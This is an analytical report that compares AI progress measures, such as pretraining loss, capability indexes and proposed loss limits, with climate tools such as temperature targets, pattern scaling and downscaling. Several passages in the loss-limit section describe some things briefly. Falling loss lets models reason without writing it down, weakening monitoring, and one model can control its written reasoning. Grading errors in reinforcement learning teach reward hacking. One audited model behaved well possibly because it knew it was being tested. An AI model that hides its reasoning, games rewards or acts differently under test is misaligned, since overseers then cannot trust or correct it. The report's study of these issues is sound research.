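The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two connected straight lines to the published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest unreleased model.

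The exact ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times and reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

The capability index had already started rising faster about two years earlier. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as before, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat during that period, so it didn't show this first acceleration. The second acceleration was much less visible in the index than in the loss.

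Several things could explain why ability has not sped up as much as the loss has fallen. Developers may need time to build good post-training on top of better pretrained models, in which case some of the gains are still to come. Equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in ability. The acceleration in loss could also be partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Anthropic's curve, which was measured on different data, also became steeper in 2026, and this makes a pure artefact less likely.

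Neither curve shows which abilities came with which loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, said of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". This was hardly a fair test for outsiders, because they had never seen the axis. OpenAI's own researchers had seen it, and one of them, Pachocki, expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

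OpenAI's models are close to that range. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and the company's released models would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, or in almost three years at the earlier rate. OpenAI's unreleased model from November is already at 0.732, according to 机器之心.

### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the curve partly to propose what he calls common limits. Developers would agree on a level, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to exceed it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes down.

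He favors loss as a measure partly because he thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction of text. A benchmark can detect only the abilities its designers thought of, and it becomes useless once models get nearly everything right. Loss has neither problem, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which gives them time to prepare.

Loss may also be a better guide to how hard a model is to monitor than to what it can do. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so the written reasoning shows less of how they reached their answers. Kaplan accepts this finding, and 机器之心 reports that he also acknowledges a related trend at Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could.

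Kaplan calls loss an "excellent research tool" and agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

First, loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. If developers had agreed in 2024 never to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. This is a serious problem for a limit based on loss alone. It is less serious for Pachocki's actual proposal, which includes other, unspecified measurements, although the proposal would then depend heavily on them.

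Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to manipulate. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. A developer could change how training ends, add a second training objective, or neglect the format of the test text. Any of these could make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To get a worse result on a capability index, a developer would have to make the product worse or lie about it.

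*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but a milder version might be harder to notice. If a developer made a model give a probability of about one in ten trillion to one token in every thousand, each of those tokens would have a loss of about 30, raising the average loss by about 0.03. That is about the same as the difference in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's next, unreleased model, which is 0.029.

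Davidmanheim thinks that most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate than loss, unless a developer deliberately sabotages the result on a known data set. A binding limit would give developers a reason to do this. Larsen and colleagues would rely on technical auditors who can read the training programs and data, and who could train a model briefly to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. But they also expect honest disagreements about what counts as manipulation, for example when a company starts to train models to predict several tokens at once.

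The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe, because companies would have a reason to train smaller pretrained models much harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic grading. A grading mistake in just one can teach a model to pursue a high score in unwanted ways, and heavier training makes this worse.

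As evidence, Kaplan published the results of an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from least to most capable pretrained model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Better pretrained models had better scores, but Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well. The comparison doesn't directly test his argument. A direct test would give a small pretrained model much more reinforcement learning than a large one until their abilities were equal, and then compare how they behave.

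Pachocki had anticipated some of this criticism. Larsen and colleagues list four problems that he named himself:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss does not correspond to any specific test that would tell developers what to do.
- The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies under such a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit ended, or if someone broke it or stole the methods, AI development could catch up very quickly. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay would give people more time, but they prefer other ways of slowing AI development.

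The two companies disagree less than their articles might suggest. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already allows for such measurements. They still disagree about whether loss alone should ever be enough reason to stop a training run.

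Both also have reason to prefer loss to training compute, the measure that lawmakers now use. The California and New York laws on frontier AI cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs. Faisal and 机器之心 report that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used less than that. Better algorithms have allowed developers to reach a lower loss with the same compute. A loss limit would account for this progress, so it would improve on a compute threshold even though it misses the effects of post-training.

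### What temperature targets can and cannot do

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold the rise in global average temperature well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. These targets do not determine how much rain will fall in East Africa or how hot the hottest day in Paris will be.

Global temperature targets are still useful. Several independent groups measure global temperature, so no government can easily misreport it. Many kinds of harm get worse as it rises, even if nobody can say exactly where. Scientists can also convert a temperature target into an emissions budget. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming. By that estimate, to keep further warming from carbon dioxide below 0.1°C, the world could emit only about 220 billion tonnes more.

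A global temperature target limits regional climate change fairly well because greenhouse gases drive most of the change in both. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back to space, would weaken that connection. In 2013, Tilmes and colleagues compared 12 climate models in an experiment that quadrupled carbon dioxide and dimmed the sun enough to cancel the added warming effect. Global temperature stayed close to its preindustrial level, but global rainfall fell by about 4.5%. Monsoon rainfall over land fell by 5 to 7% in several regions, including East Asia and North America.

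The cause is the energy limit on rainfall. Extra carbon dioxide makes it harder for the atmosphere to lose heat, and dimming the sun cools the surface without removing this effect. A planet with more carbon dioxide and less sunlight therefore gets less rain than an unchanged planet at the same temperature.

Post-training can change a model's abilities while its average loss stays the same, much as solar geoengineering can change regional climates while the global average temperature stays the same. This comparison is the report's own. A limit on either average works well only if these methods are not used much. No government has yet tried to cool the planet with large-scale solar geoengineering, but every major AI company uses post-training.

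The size of the effect also differs. In the same set of model experiments, Kravitz and colleagues found that the balance between rainfall and evaporation changed by less than 0.2 millimetres a day over 92% of the globe, so keeping the temperature constant prevented most regional changes even with four times the carbon dioxide. In AI, o3 scored 22 index points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, a gain nearly as large as the one from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

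Manipulation is also a bigger problem for loss than for global temperature. A company can change its reported loss with a few lines of code, whereas a government that wanted to meet a temperature target without cutting emissions would have to change the planet's temperature, and the rest of the world would notice.

Larsen and colleagues worry about unused training methods, which have a close parallel in geoengineering. If carbon dioxide kept building up while reflecting sunlight held the temperature down, suddenly stopping the reflection would bring much of the suppressed warming within years. Jones and colleagues found this rapid warming in all 11 climate models they compared in 2013. Nobody could tell from the earlier temperature record how much warming was being suppressed, just as nobody could tell from a loss held at an agreed limit how many better training methods a company had in reserve.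 Larsen and colleagues would therefore be much more in favour of a loss limit if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

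## Pattern scaling and capability indexes

A single number can be useful for forecasting local climate or a model's abilities, even though global averages and losses do not determine them. Pattern scaling, which starts from global warming, and capability indexes, which start from benchmark scores, both work well as long as the causes of the change stay the same.

### How pattern scaling works

Pattern scaling goes back to a 1990 study by Santer and colleagues. It rests on the assumption that each place changes in proportion to global warming:

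local change = b(x) × global warming

- x is the place, usually one grid cell of a climate model.
- b(x) is the coefficient for that place. A map of all the coefficients is the pattern.

Global warming of 2°C gives 3°C of local warming if b is 1.5, and 1°C if b is 0.5. The formula also works for other quantities, such as rainfall. For the same 2°C, a place with a rainfall coefficient of −0.1 millimetres a day per degree would lose 0.2 millimetres of rain a day.

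To find the coefficients, researchers take runs of a full climate model and, for each grid cell, fit a straight line to the local change as a function of global warming. The slope is b(x). Alternatively, they subtract the local average for an early period from the local average for a later one and divide by the global warming between the two periods. Both methods reproduce climate model output well for annual rainfall, according to *Exploring precipitation pattern scaling methodologies and robustness among CMIP5 models*.

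Once researchers have the pattern, they can estimate the effects of a new emissions pathway almost instantly. In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) estimate that simulating one pathway five times with a full climate model costs about $325,000 in rented computing. Their version of pattern scaling uses one straight line to convert cumulative carbon dioxide emissions into global warming and another to convert global warming into the local change.

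### How accurate it is

Lütjens and colleagues tested pattern scaling on ClimateBench, a standard test for emulators, which are fast approximations of climate models. Each emulator learns from six simulated scenarios and then predicts the average climate of 2080 to 2100 in a seventh, which has moderate emissions. The researchers compared pattern scaling, which had about 28,000 fitted parameters, with several other emulators, including ClimaX, a neural network with 108 million.

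| Regional quantity | Error of pattern scaling compared with ClimaX |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 8% lower |
| Rainfall | 15% lower |
| Heavy rainfall | 16% lower |
| Gap between daily high and low temperatures | 20% higher |

Aerosols strongly influence the last quantity. ClimaX had maps of aerosol emissions to work with, while pattern scaling used only carbon dioxide.

The result for rainfall was surprising because local rainfall often doesn't change linearly with global warming. In Southeast Asia, for example, local temperature rises almost in proportion to global warming, but rainfall follows a more complicated curve. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that random fluctuations were hiding these curves, since ClimateBench averages only three runs per scenario. A neural network is flexible enough that it can fit a slow random swing as if emissions had caused it.

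They checked this with a different climate model that had 50 runs per scenario, and with a smaller neural network. Pattern scaling predicted regional rainfall better than the network when both were trained on averages of three runs. With about six runs the two were equally good, and with all 50 the network had a slightly smaller error, 0.075 millimetres a day against 0.079. For temperature, pattern scaling was better however many runs they used. With all 50, its error was 0.10°C, compared with 0.14°C for the network.

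The same problem could affect comparisons of methods for forecasting AI abilities, because researchers usually have only one training run per model. A flexible method may fit the random variation in individual runs, in which case a simple method will look better than it would with more data.

The ClimateBench test was fairly easy in one respect, since the emissions in the seventh scenario lay between those of scenarios used to train the emulators. The test also measured how well the emulators imitate a climate model, which may be wrong. Most climate models underestimate how fast western Europe's hottest days are warming, so coefficients fitted to those models would be too low there. HELIX's *Effectiveness of pattern scaling* (2018), a report from a European research project, notes that pattern scaling's errors are small compared with other uncertainties, such as the choice of climate model.

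### Why the patterns are stable

It may seem strange that a fixed pattern works at all, because the pattern effect described earlier depends on the pattern of warming changing over time. Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models*, explain both with a simple energy balance for each region. If forcing grows exponentially and no extra heat moves between regions, a region's warming is:

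warming = R / (k × (1 + τ/τ0))

- R is the forcing at that moment.
- k is the extra energy that the region loses to space for each degree it warms.
- τ is the region's response time. It is long where deep water absorbs a lot of heat.
- τ0 is the time over which the forcing grows by a factor of about 2.7.

Only R changes over time. If R is the same everywhere, it cancels when we divide a region's warming by the global mean, so the ratio stays constant. The table shows the ratios for a planet divided into three equal regions, calculated from the values that Giani and colleagues used, with τ0 = 50 years.

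| Region | k | τ (years) | Warming relative to the global mean while forcing grows | The same ratio long after forcing has stopped changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.86 | 1.5 | 1.91 | 1.11 |
| Low-latitude ocean | 2.0 | 9.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| High-latitude ocean | 0.67 | 280 | 0.38 | 1.42 |

The high-latitude ocean warms least while forcing is growing, but it eventually warms the most. When modellers suddenly quadruple carbon dioxide, land warms within a few years while this ocean takes centuries, so the pattern of warming keeps changing. In most scenarios for this century, forcing grows gradually and the regions warm in step. They also warm in step if heat spreads from regions that have warmed more to those that have warmed less, and approximately in step if forcing grows linearly.

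Giani and colleagues then examined averages over the newest generation of climate models. The ratios for land, the tropical ocean and the ice-free part of the Southern Ocean barely differed between the scenarios with the lowest and highest emissions, and they hardly changed over time. The Arctic warmed three to four times as much as the globe, but its ratio depended on the scenario and the date.

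Pattern scaling becomes unreliable in three situations:

- **Forcing peaks and then declines.** In one example with the three regions, global warming passes 2°C on the way up and again on the way down. The high-latitude ocean has warmed by 0.5°C the first time and 1.5°C the second. A single fitted coefficient gives 0.8°C both times.
- **A local feedback changes.** Melting ice amplifies warming in the Arctic, but only until the ice is gone. In a simplified simulation that included it, pattern scaling was eventually wrong by more than 5°C in the Arctic.
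- **The mix of forcings changes.** Greenhouse gases spread around the world, while aerosols mainly cool the regions near their sources. East Asia warmed more in climate models than pattern scaling had indicated, and the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes reports that falling aerosol emissions were the main reason.

### One number for a language model

For language models, the closest counterpart to pattern scaling is the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. They needed a way to compare AI models that had not taken the same tests. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

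score = s(a × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C = D scores 50%.
- a is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. The score rises quickly with capability if a is large.
- s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

With a = 1, a model scores 12% when its capability is 2 below the difficulty and 88% when it is 2 above. Unlike in pattern scaling, the same gain in capability adds many points in the middle of the curve and few at either end.

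Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This is about a fifth of the possible combinations, but enough models were scored on overlapping sets of benchmarks to place all the benchmarks on one scale. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every C and D changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues fixed it by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

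The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from runs with different reasoning times, the index uses the highest.

Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They had used these same scores to fit the formula, so the percentages overstate how well it would forecast new results.

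A better test used the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of this length for about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A combined index therefore seems to predict performance on other tasks better than a typical single benchmark does.

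The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, with an uncertainty range of 0.45 to 0.67. In principle, this trend can be used to forecast scores on a single benchmark. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so it would score 10% on a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 4. A year later, the best model would have a capability of 3.2 and score 50%, and after two years the best score would be 90%. Given the uncertainty in the trend, the one-year forecast would range from 40 to 62%.

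The difficulty and slope of a new benchmark are much harder to estimate than this example suggests. GPT-5 would also score 10% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 3.75 and a slope of 2, but the forecast for the following year would be 25% instead of 50%. Weaker models' scores hardly help to distinguish the two benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, with a capability of 2.28, would score about 2% on one and 5% on the other, a difference of one or two questions on a 50-question test. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks because almost all the available scores were on the flat part of the curve.

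A capability index also has a less stable relationship with its main driver than global temperature does. Global warming is almost proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and there are physical reasons to expect this to continue. Within a family of AI models built in the same way, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but developers keep finding better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that these would raise capability by about 0.3 a year if compute stayed the same, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A forecaster therefore has to predict improvements in methods as well as growth in compute before predicting performance on individual tasks.

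### A few factors behind many scores

One number may not be enough to describe a model. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto looked for the smallest set of numbers that would be enough. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models.

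The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%. The first was a general average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third was mainly programming. The first component's share is large partly because the models ranged from very small to very large, and most scores rise with size. Among models of similar size, differences in specialization would probably account for more of the variation.

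Ruan and colleagues linked these components to training compute within each family:

component = θ × log(compute) + ν

The line explained at least 94% of the variation in the first component in each of the 12 plotted families, but the constants θ and ν differ between families. Ten times as much compute raised the first component by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but only 0.13 in OPT, an older family. Similarly, the same forcing produces more warming in some climate models than in others.

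They then fitted an S-shaped curve across all model families to predict scores on other tasks from the components. For the main tests, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The table compares these predictions with predictions from training compute alone on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The errors are square roots of the published mean squared errors. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by fitting the curve to even weaker models and leaving out a benchmark of maths problems.

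| Task | Typical error using compute (points) | Typical error using other benchmark scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions remained accurate. This is stronger evidence than the original test because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist.

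GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps, could also be predicted from weaker models' results. The typical errors were about 1.5 and 6 points on two collections of agent tasks. But the first collection had only two held-out models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the second had only GPT-4.

These predictions relied on the stronger models' scores on the ordinary benchmarks, which were available only after those models had been trained and tested. An earlier evaluation on ClimateBench gave pattern scaling a similar advantage by using the test scenario's true global temperature, while the other emulators had to work from emissions. Lütjens and colleagues corrected this by estimating global temperature from emissions. To forecast an AI model's abilities before training, a developer would likewise have to predict the components from compute, and errors in that step would add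 to those in the table.

Even after a model exists, a developer could use the method to estimate how it would do on a slow, expensive test by running a few cheap ones. Ruan and colleagues found that results from 12 well-chosen models were enough to reproduce their main trends for two ways of improving answers, one of which was asking a model to write out its reasoning.

### When the causes change

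A made-up example shows how a change in forcings can make a good fit predict badly. Suppose that greenhouse gases warm a region by 1.2°C for each degree they add to the global mean, while aerosols cool it by 3°C for each degree they subtract. At first, greenhouse gases add 1.5°C to the global mean and aerosols subtract 0.5°C. The globe has warmed by 1°C and the region by 0.3°C, so b is 0.3. Later, greenhouse gases add 2°C, but cleaner air has reduced the aerosol cooling to 0.1°C. Global warming is now 1.9°C. With b at 0.3, pattern scaling predicts local warming of about 0.6°C, but the region has warmed by 2.1°C.

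Post-training can have a similar effect on AI models, although this comparison is the report's own. Pretraining improves performance on a broad range of tasks, while reinforcement learning concentrates on tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming and mathematics. If developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, scores on those tasks can rise faster relative to other scores than before.

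Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's task lengths, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning programs. On the first three, reasoning models jumped ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the results best, with no sign of acceleration.

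WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, each point gained on the index now comes with a smaller gain on WeirdML than before, and a relation fitted to older models would overestimate recent progress on WeirdML. The evidence is weak because there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

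Differences between companies' models show more directly that a single score can hide specialization. Ho and colleagues' formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and overestimated the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. In 2025, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found that the second most important component in such data was "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with poor vision and mathematics.

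Climate researchers have begun to handle changing forcings by giving emulators more than one input. In *GCMagicc v1*, Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026) trained an emulator on 32 climate models and historical weather data. Besides global temperature, it takes separate values for the forcing from greenhouse gases, aerosols, ozone, the sun and volcanoes. However, they have not tested it on scenarios with unusually large changes in aerosols.

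An AI version could use pretraining compute and the amount of reinforcement learning on each type of task as separate inputs. A forecaster could then distinguish between two models that have the same index but reached it in different ways. The main obstacle is probably a lack of data, because companies rarely publish how they divided their post-training between tasks. Climate modellers, by contrast, can run a simulation in which only aerosols change.

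### The scatter around the fitted value

Even a perfect pattern gives only the forced response, not the wide spread between runs that Deser and colleagues found in places such as Seattle. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari, 2025) adds this variability with a generative model similar to those that create images. Pattern scaling first estimates average local warming for each month of the year, and the generative model then produces many possible maps of temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind around that average.

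Damage often depends on a combination of conditions. A crop may survive a hot month or a dry month but not one that is both. Separate averages for temperature and rainfall do not show how often hot and dry conditions coincide. Bouabid and colleagues' emulator learns such combinations from more than 40 runs of each climate model. Its errors are small compared with the climate model's internal variability, but the emulator does badly where the seasonal cycle changes sharply.

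Capability indexes have no equivalent. The uncertainty ranges that Epoch AI publishes can be wide (94 to 125 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters), but they describe uncertainty about the finished model, not how much the result might have varied if its developer had trained it again. Using each model's highest score on a benchmark also hides some of the variation between test conditions.

### Relations across many models

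Climate scientists also narrow uncertain projections by fitting relations across climate models. Such a relation, called an emergent constraint, links a quantity they can observe today to one they want to predict. "Emergent" here means that the relation appears when many models are compared, and does not refer to sudden abilities.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that low clouds shrink in warm years in every climate model, but by different amounts. Models in which they shrink more also have a higher climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A line through the models might be:

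sensitivity = 2°C + 0.5 × cloud loss in percent per degree

If satellites show that real clouds shrink by 2% per degree, the line gives a sensitivity of 3°C. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent in the same way, using its measured scores on ordinary benchmarks and a curve fitted to other models.

Such relations can weaken in a new generation of models. In 2020, Schlund and colleagues tested 11 published emergent constraints on climate sensitivity, most of which came from the previous generation of climate models. Nearly all were weaker in the new generation, many much weaker, and the resulting ranges for climate sensitivity were 51% wider on average. Changes in how the models represent clouds probably explain much of the decline. Some of the original relations may also have been coincidences, since researchers had few models and could try many predictors.

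In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test over several generations of AI models. They asked what score a developer could reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute, and fitted an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. The curve describes what good post-training can achieve, so the many models with poor post-training hardly affect it.

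Researchers divided openly available models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks (difficult reasoning, science, multi-step stories and professional knowledge), the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent on following instructions, too many new models were above the curve in the earliest test.

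An error of two points matters because if 96% of models are below the curve instead of 98%, twice as many exceed it as intended. The later periods were only three months long, and the tests covered only amounts of compute already present in the earlier period. A curve that did not depend on compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

In a longer and more encouraging check, Zhang and colleagues collected results for about 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The older curves were still above the best of these scores on most benchmarks, with mathematics the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit rose over the whole data set from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Both increases are probably due in part to models of the same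 size being trained on more data, which the curves based on compute would take into account.

The benchmarks with unstable relations were also the ones where post-training made a large difference. Pretrained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. So a relation with pretraining compute may be more reliable for tasks that depend mostly on knowledge than for tasks that developers can improve through post-training. This is a reasonable guess based on only six benchmarks.

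### Models with common ancestors

Relationships across models look more certain than they are if the models are not independent. Climate research centres share computer code, so two models with different names may calculate clouds in almost the same way. AI models are often even more closely related. Many of the thousands of models that Zhang and colleagues examined are versions of the same pretrained model with different post-training.

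With 20 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If those 20 models contain only as much independent information as eight, the threshold rises to about 0.71. A correlation of 0.6 would then be consistent with chance, although it looks convincing on a chart with 20 points.

Common ancestors can also make a held-out test too easy. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, so the smallest Llama 2 model was used for fitting and the larger ones for testing. Success in this test shows that the relation extends to larger models, but it is weaker evidence that the relation holds for an unfamiliar family. Their later test on new models only partly fixed this problem, because some of those models were successors to models in the original data.

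Meinshausen and colleagues tested their climate emulator more strictly by leaving out whole families of climate models. AI researchers could similarly fit a capability index's difficulties and slopes without any models from one company. They could then estimate the capabilities of that company's models from some benchmarks and predict their scores on the rest. Leaving out Anthropic's models, for example, would show how much the index underestimates a model that is unusually good at programming.

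## Statistical downscaling and two-step prediction of task scores

Pattern scaling reduces the state of the planet to one number, global warming. Statistical downscaling uses more of a climate model's output, such as winds, humidity and air pressure over a wide area, and converts it into local weather with a relation fitted to past observations. AI researchers forecast benchmark scores similarly, by predicting a model's loss on a task and then converting that loss into a score with a curve fitted to smaller models. Both methods assume that a relation fitted to past or small-scale data will still hold in the future or at larger scale, which is called the stationarity assumption.

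### From large-scale weather to local weather

Spain's national plan for adapting to climate change uses a downscaling system that illustrates the usual steps. González-Abad, Iturbide and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training for deep statistical climate downscaling*, describe how it works:

1. Choose the predictors. The system uses air temperature, humidity and wind at three heights, plus air pressure at sea level, over an area much larger than Spain. For the past, these values come from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of the weather that combines observations with a weather model. The researchers averaged them onto a grid about as coarse as that of a global climate model.
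2. Fit the predictors to local observations. A neural network learned to calculate each day's temperature and rainfall at 21,885 points, five kilometres apart, from that day's predictors.
3. Check the fit on years that the network did not see in training.
4. Apply the fit to a climate model's simulation of the future, here 2071 to 2100, after adjusting the mean and variance of its predictors to match the reanalysis.

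Statistical downscaling uses broad weather patterns from the climate model as predictors because the model simulates them better than it simulates rain in one valley. *Statistical downscaling skill under present climate conditions* (Maraun, Widmann and Gutiérrez, 2018) lists three conditions that must hold for the method to work. The climate model has to simulate the predictors well, now and in the future. The predictors have to explain most of the local variation, including the local response to climate change. The fitted formula has to have a suitable form, so that it still works somewhat outside the observed range.

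One of these conditions can easily hold while another fails. Air pressure, for example, largely determines where the wind comes from, so it can explain why one summer day is hotter than the next. But a southerly wind will be hotter in a warmer climate, even with the same pressure pattern. A formula that used only pressure could predict past temperatures well but miss most of the future warming.

### Quantile mapping

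Bias correction starts from the climate model's own value for the local quantity and adjusts it. In the simplest version, if the model's past summers were 2°C too cool, researchers add 2°C to its future summers. Quantile mapping makes a separate correction for each part of the distribution:

x' = F_obs⁻¹(F_model(x))

- x is a value from the climate model, such as one day's high temperature.
- F_model(x) is the share of the model's past days with a value of x or lower.
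- F_obs⁻¹ turns that share back into a temperature, using past observations.
- x' is the corrected value.

The table shows made-up daily highs for one place.

| Share of past days at or below this value | Climate model | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18°C | 20°C |
| 50% | 22°C | 25°C |
| 90% | 26°C | 32°C |
| 100% | 28°C | 36°C |

A simulated high of 26°C becomes 32°C, because 90% of the model's past days were no hotter than 26°C and 90% of the observed days were no hotter than 32°C.

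Now suppose that every day warms by 5°C, both in the model and in reality. The median high is then 27°C in the model and 30°C in reality. In the past, 27°C was near the top of the model's range, so the mapping still applies the correction for a very hot day and raises it to 34°C, halfway between the last two rows. The projection is 4°C too hot, although the climate model got the warming exactly right. Simulated highs above 28°C are not in the table. A common rule is to give all of them the correction for the hottest past day, here 8°C.

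Researchers can avoid this error by subtracting the model's warming before the mapping and adding it back afterwards. The simulated 27°C then becomes 22°C, which maps to 25°C, and adding the warming back gives the correct 30°C. But this fix assumes that the right correction depends on how unusual a day is for its time, not on its actual temperature.

### Testing the methods on the present climate

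VALUE, a European research network, compared downscaling methods by having them reproduce the daily weather at 86 stations from 1979 to 2008. It gave the methods reanalysis data instead of a climate model's output, so their inputs were almost free of error and most mistakes had to come from the downscaling itself.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bias correction, including quantile mapping | Distribution of daily values | Keeps most errors in the timing of the weather and in how it varies from place to place |
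| Regression without a random element | Average temperature and rainfall | Nearly every other aspect of daily rainfall |
| Regression with a random element | Almost all aspects of daily rainfall at a single station | Variation between years; similarity between neighbouring stations |
| Analogs, which reuse the weather of similar past days | Distribution of daily values | Long warm and cold spells; conditions unlike any in the past |

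Regression without a random element fails for rainfall because the predictors explain only a small part of it. If a certain weather pattern brings 20 millimetres of rain on one day in four and none on the other three, the regression gives 5 millimetres on all four days. The average is right, but there are no dry days and no heavy rain. A random element solves this at one station, but if each station gets its own random numbers, neighbouring stations no longer have their wet days together, which matters for floods. Widmann, Bedia and colleagues examined this problem for more than 40 methods in *Validation of spatial variability in downscaling results*. Almost all the methods in the VALUE comparison represented this spatial variability poorly or inherited it from their input.

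Some good results were also misleading. A few regressions predicted temperature well because their inputs included the surface temperature of the surrounding grid cell. The reanalysis gets that temperature right, but a free-running climate model probably would not, so these regressions would do much worse in a real projection.

### What a correction cannot repair

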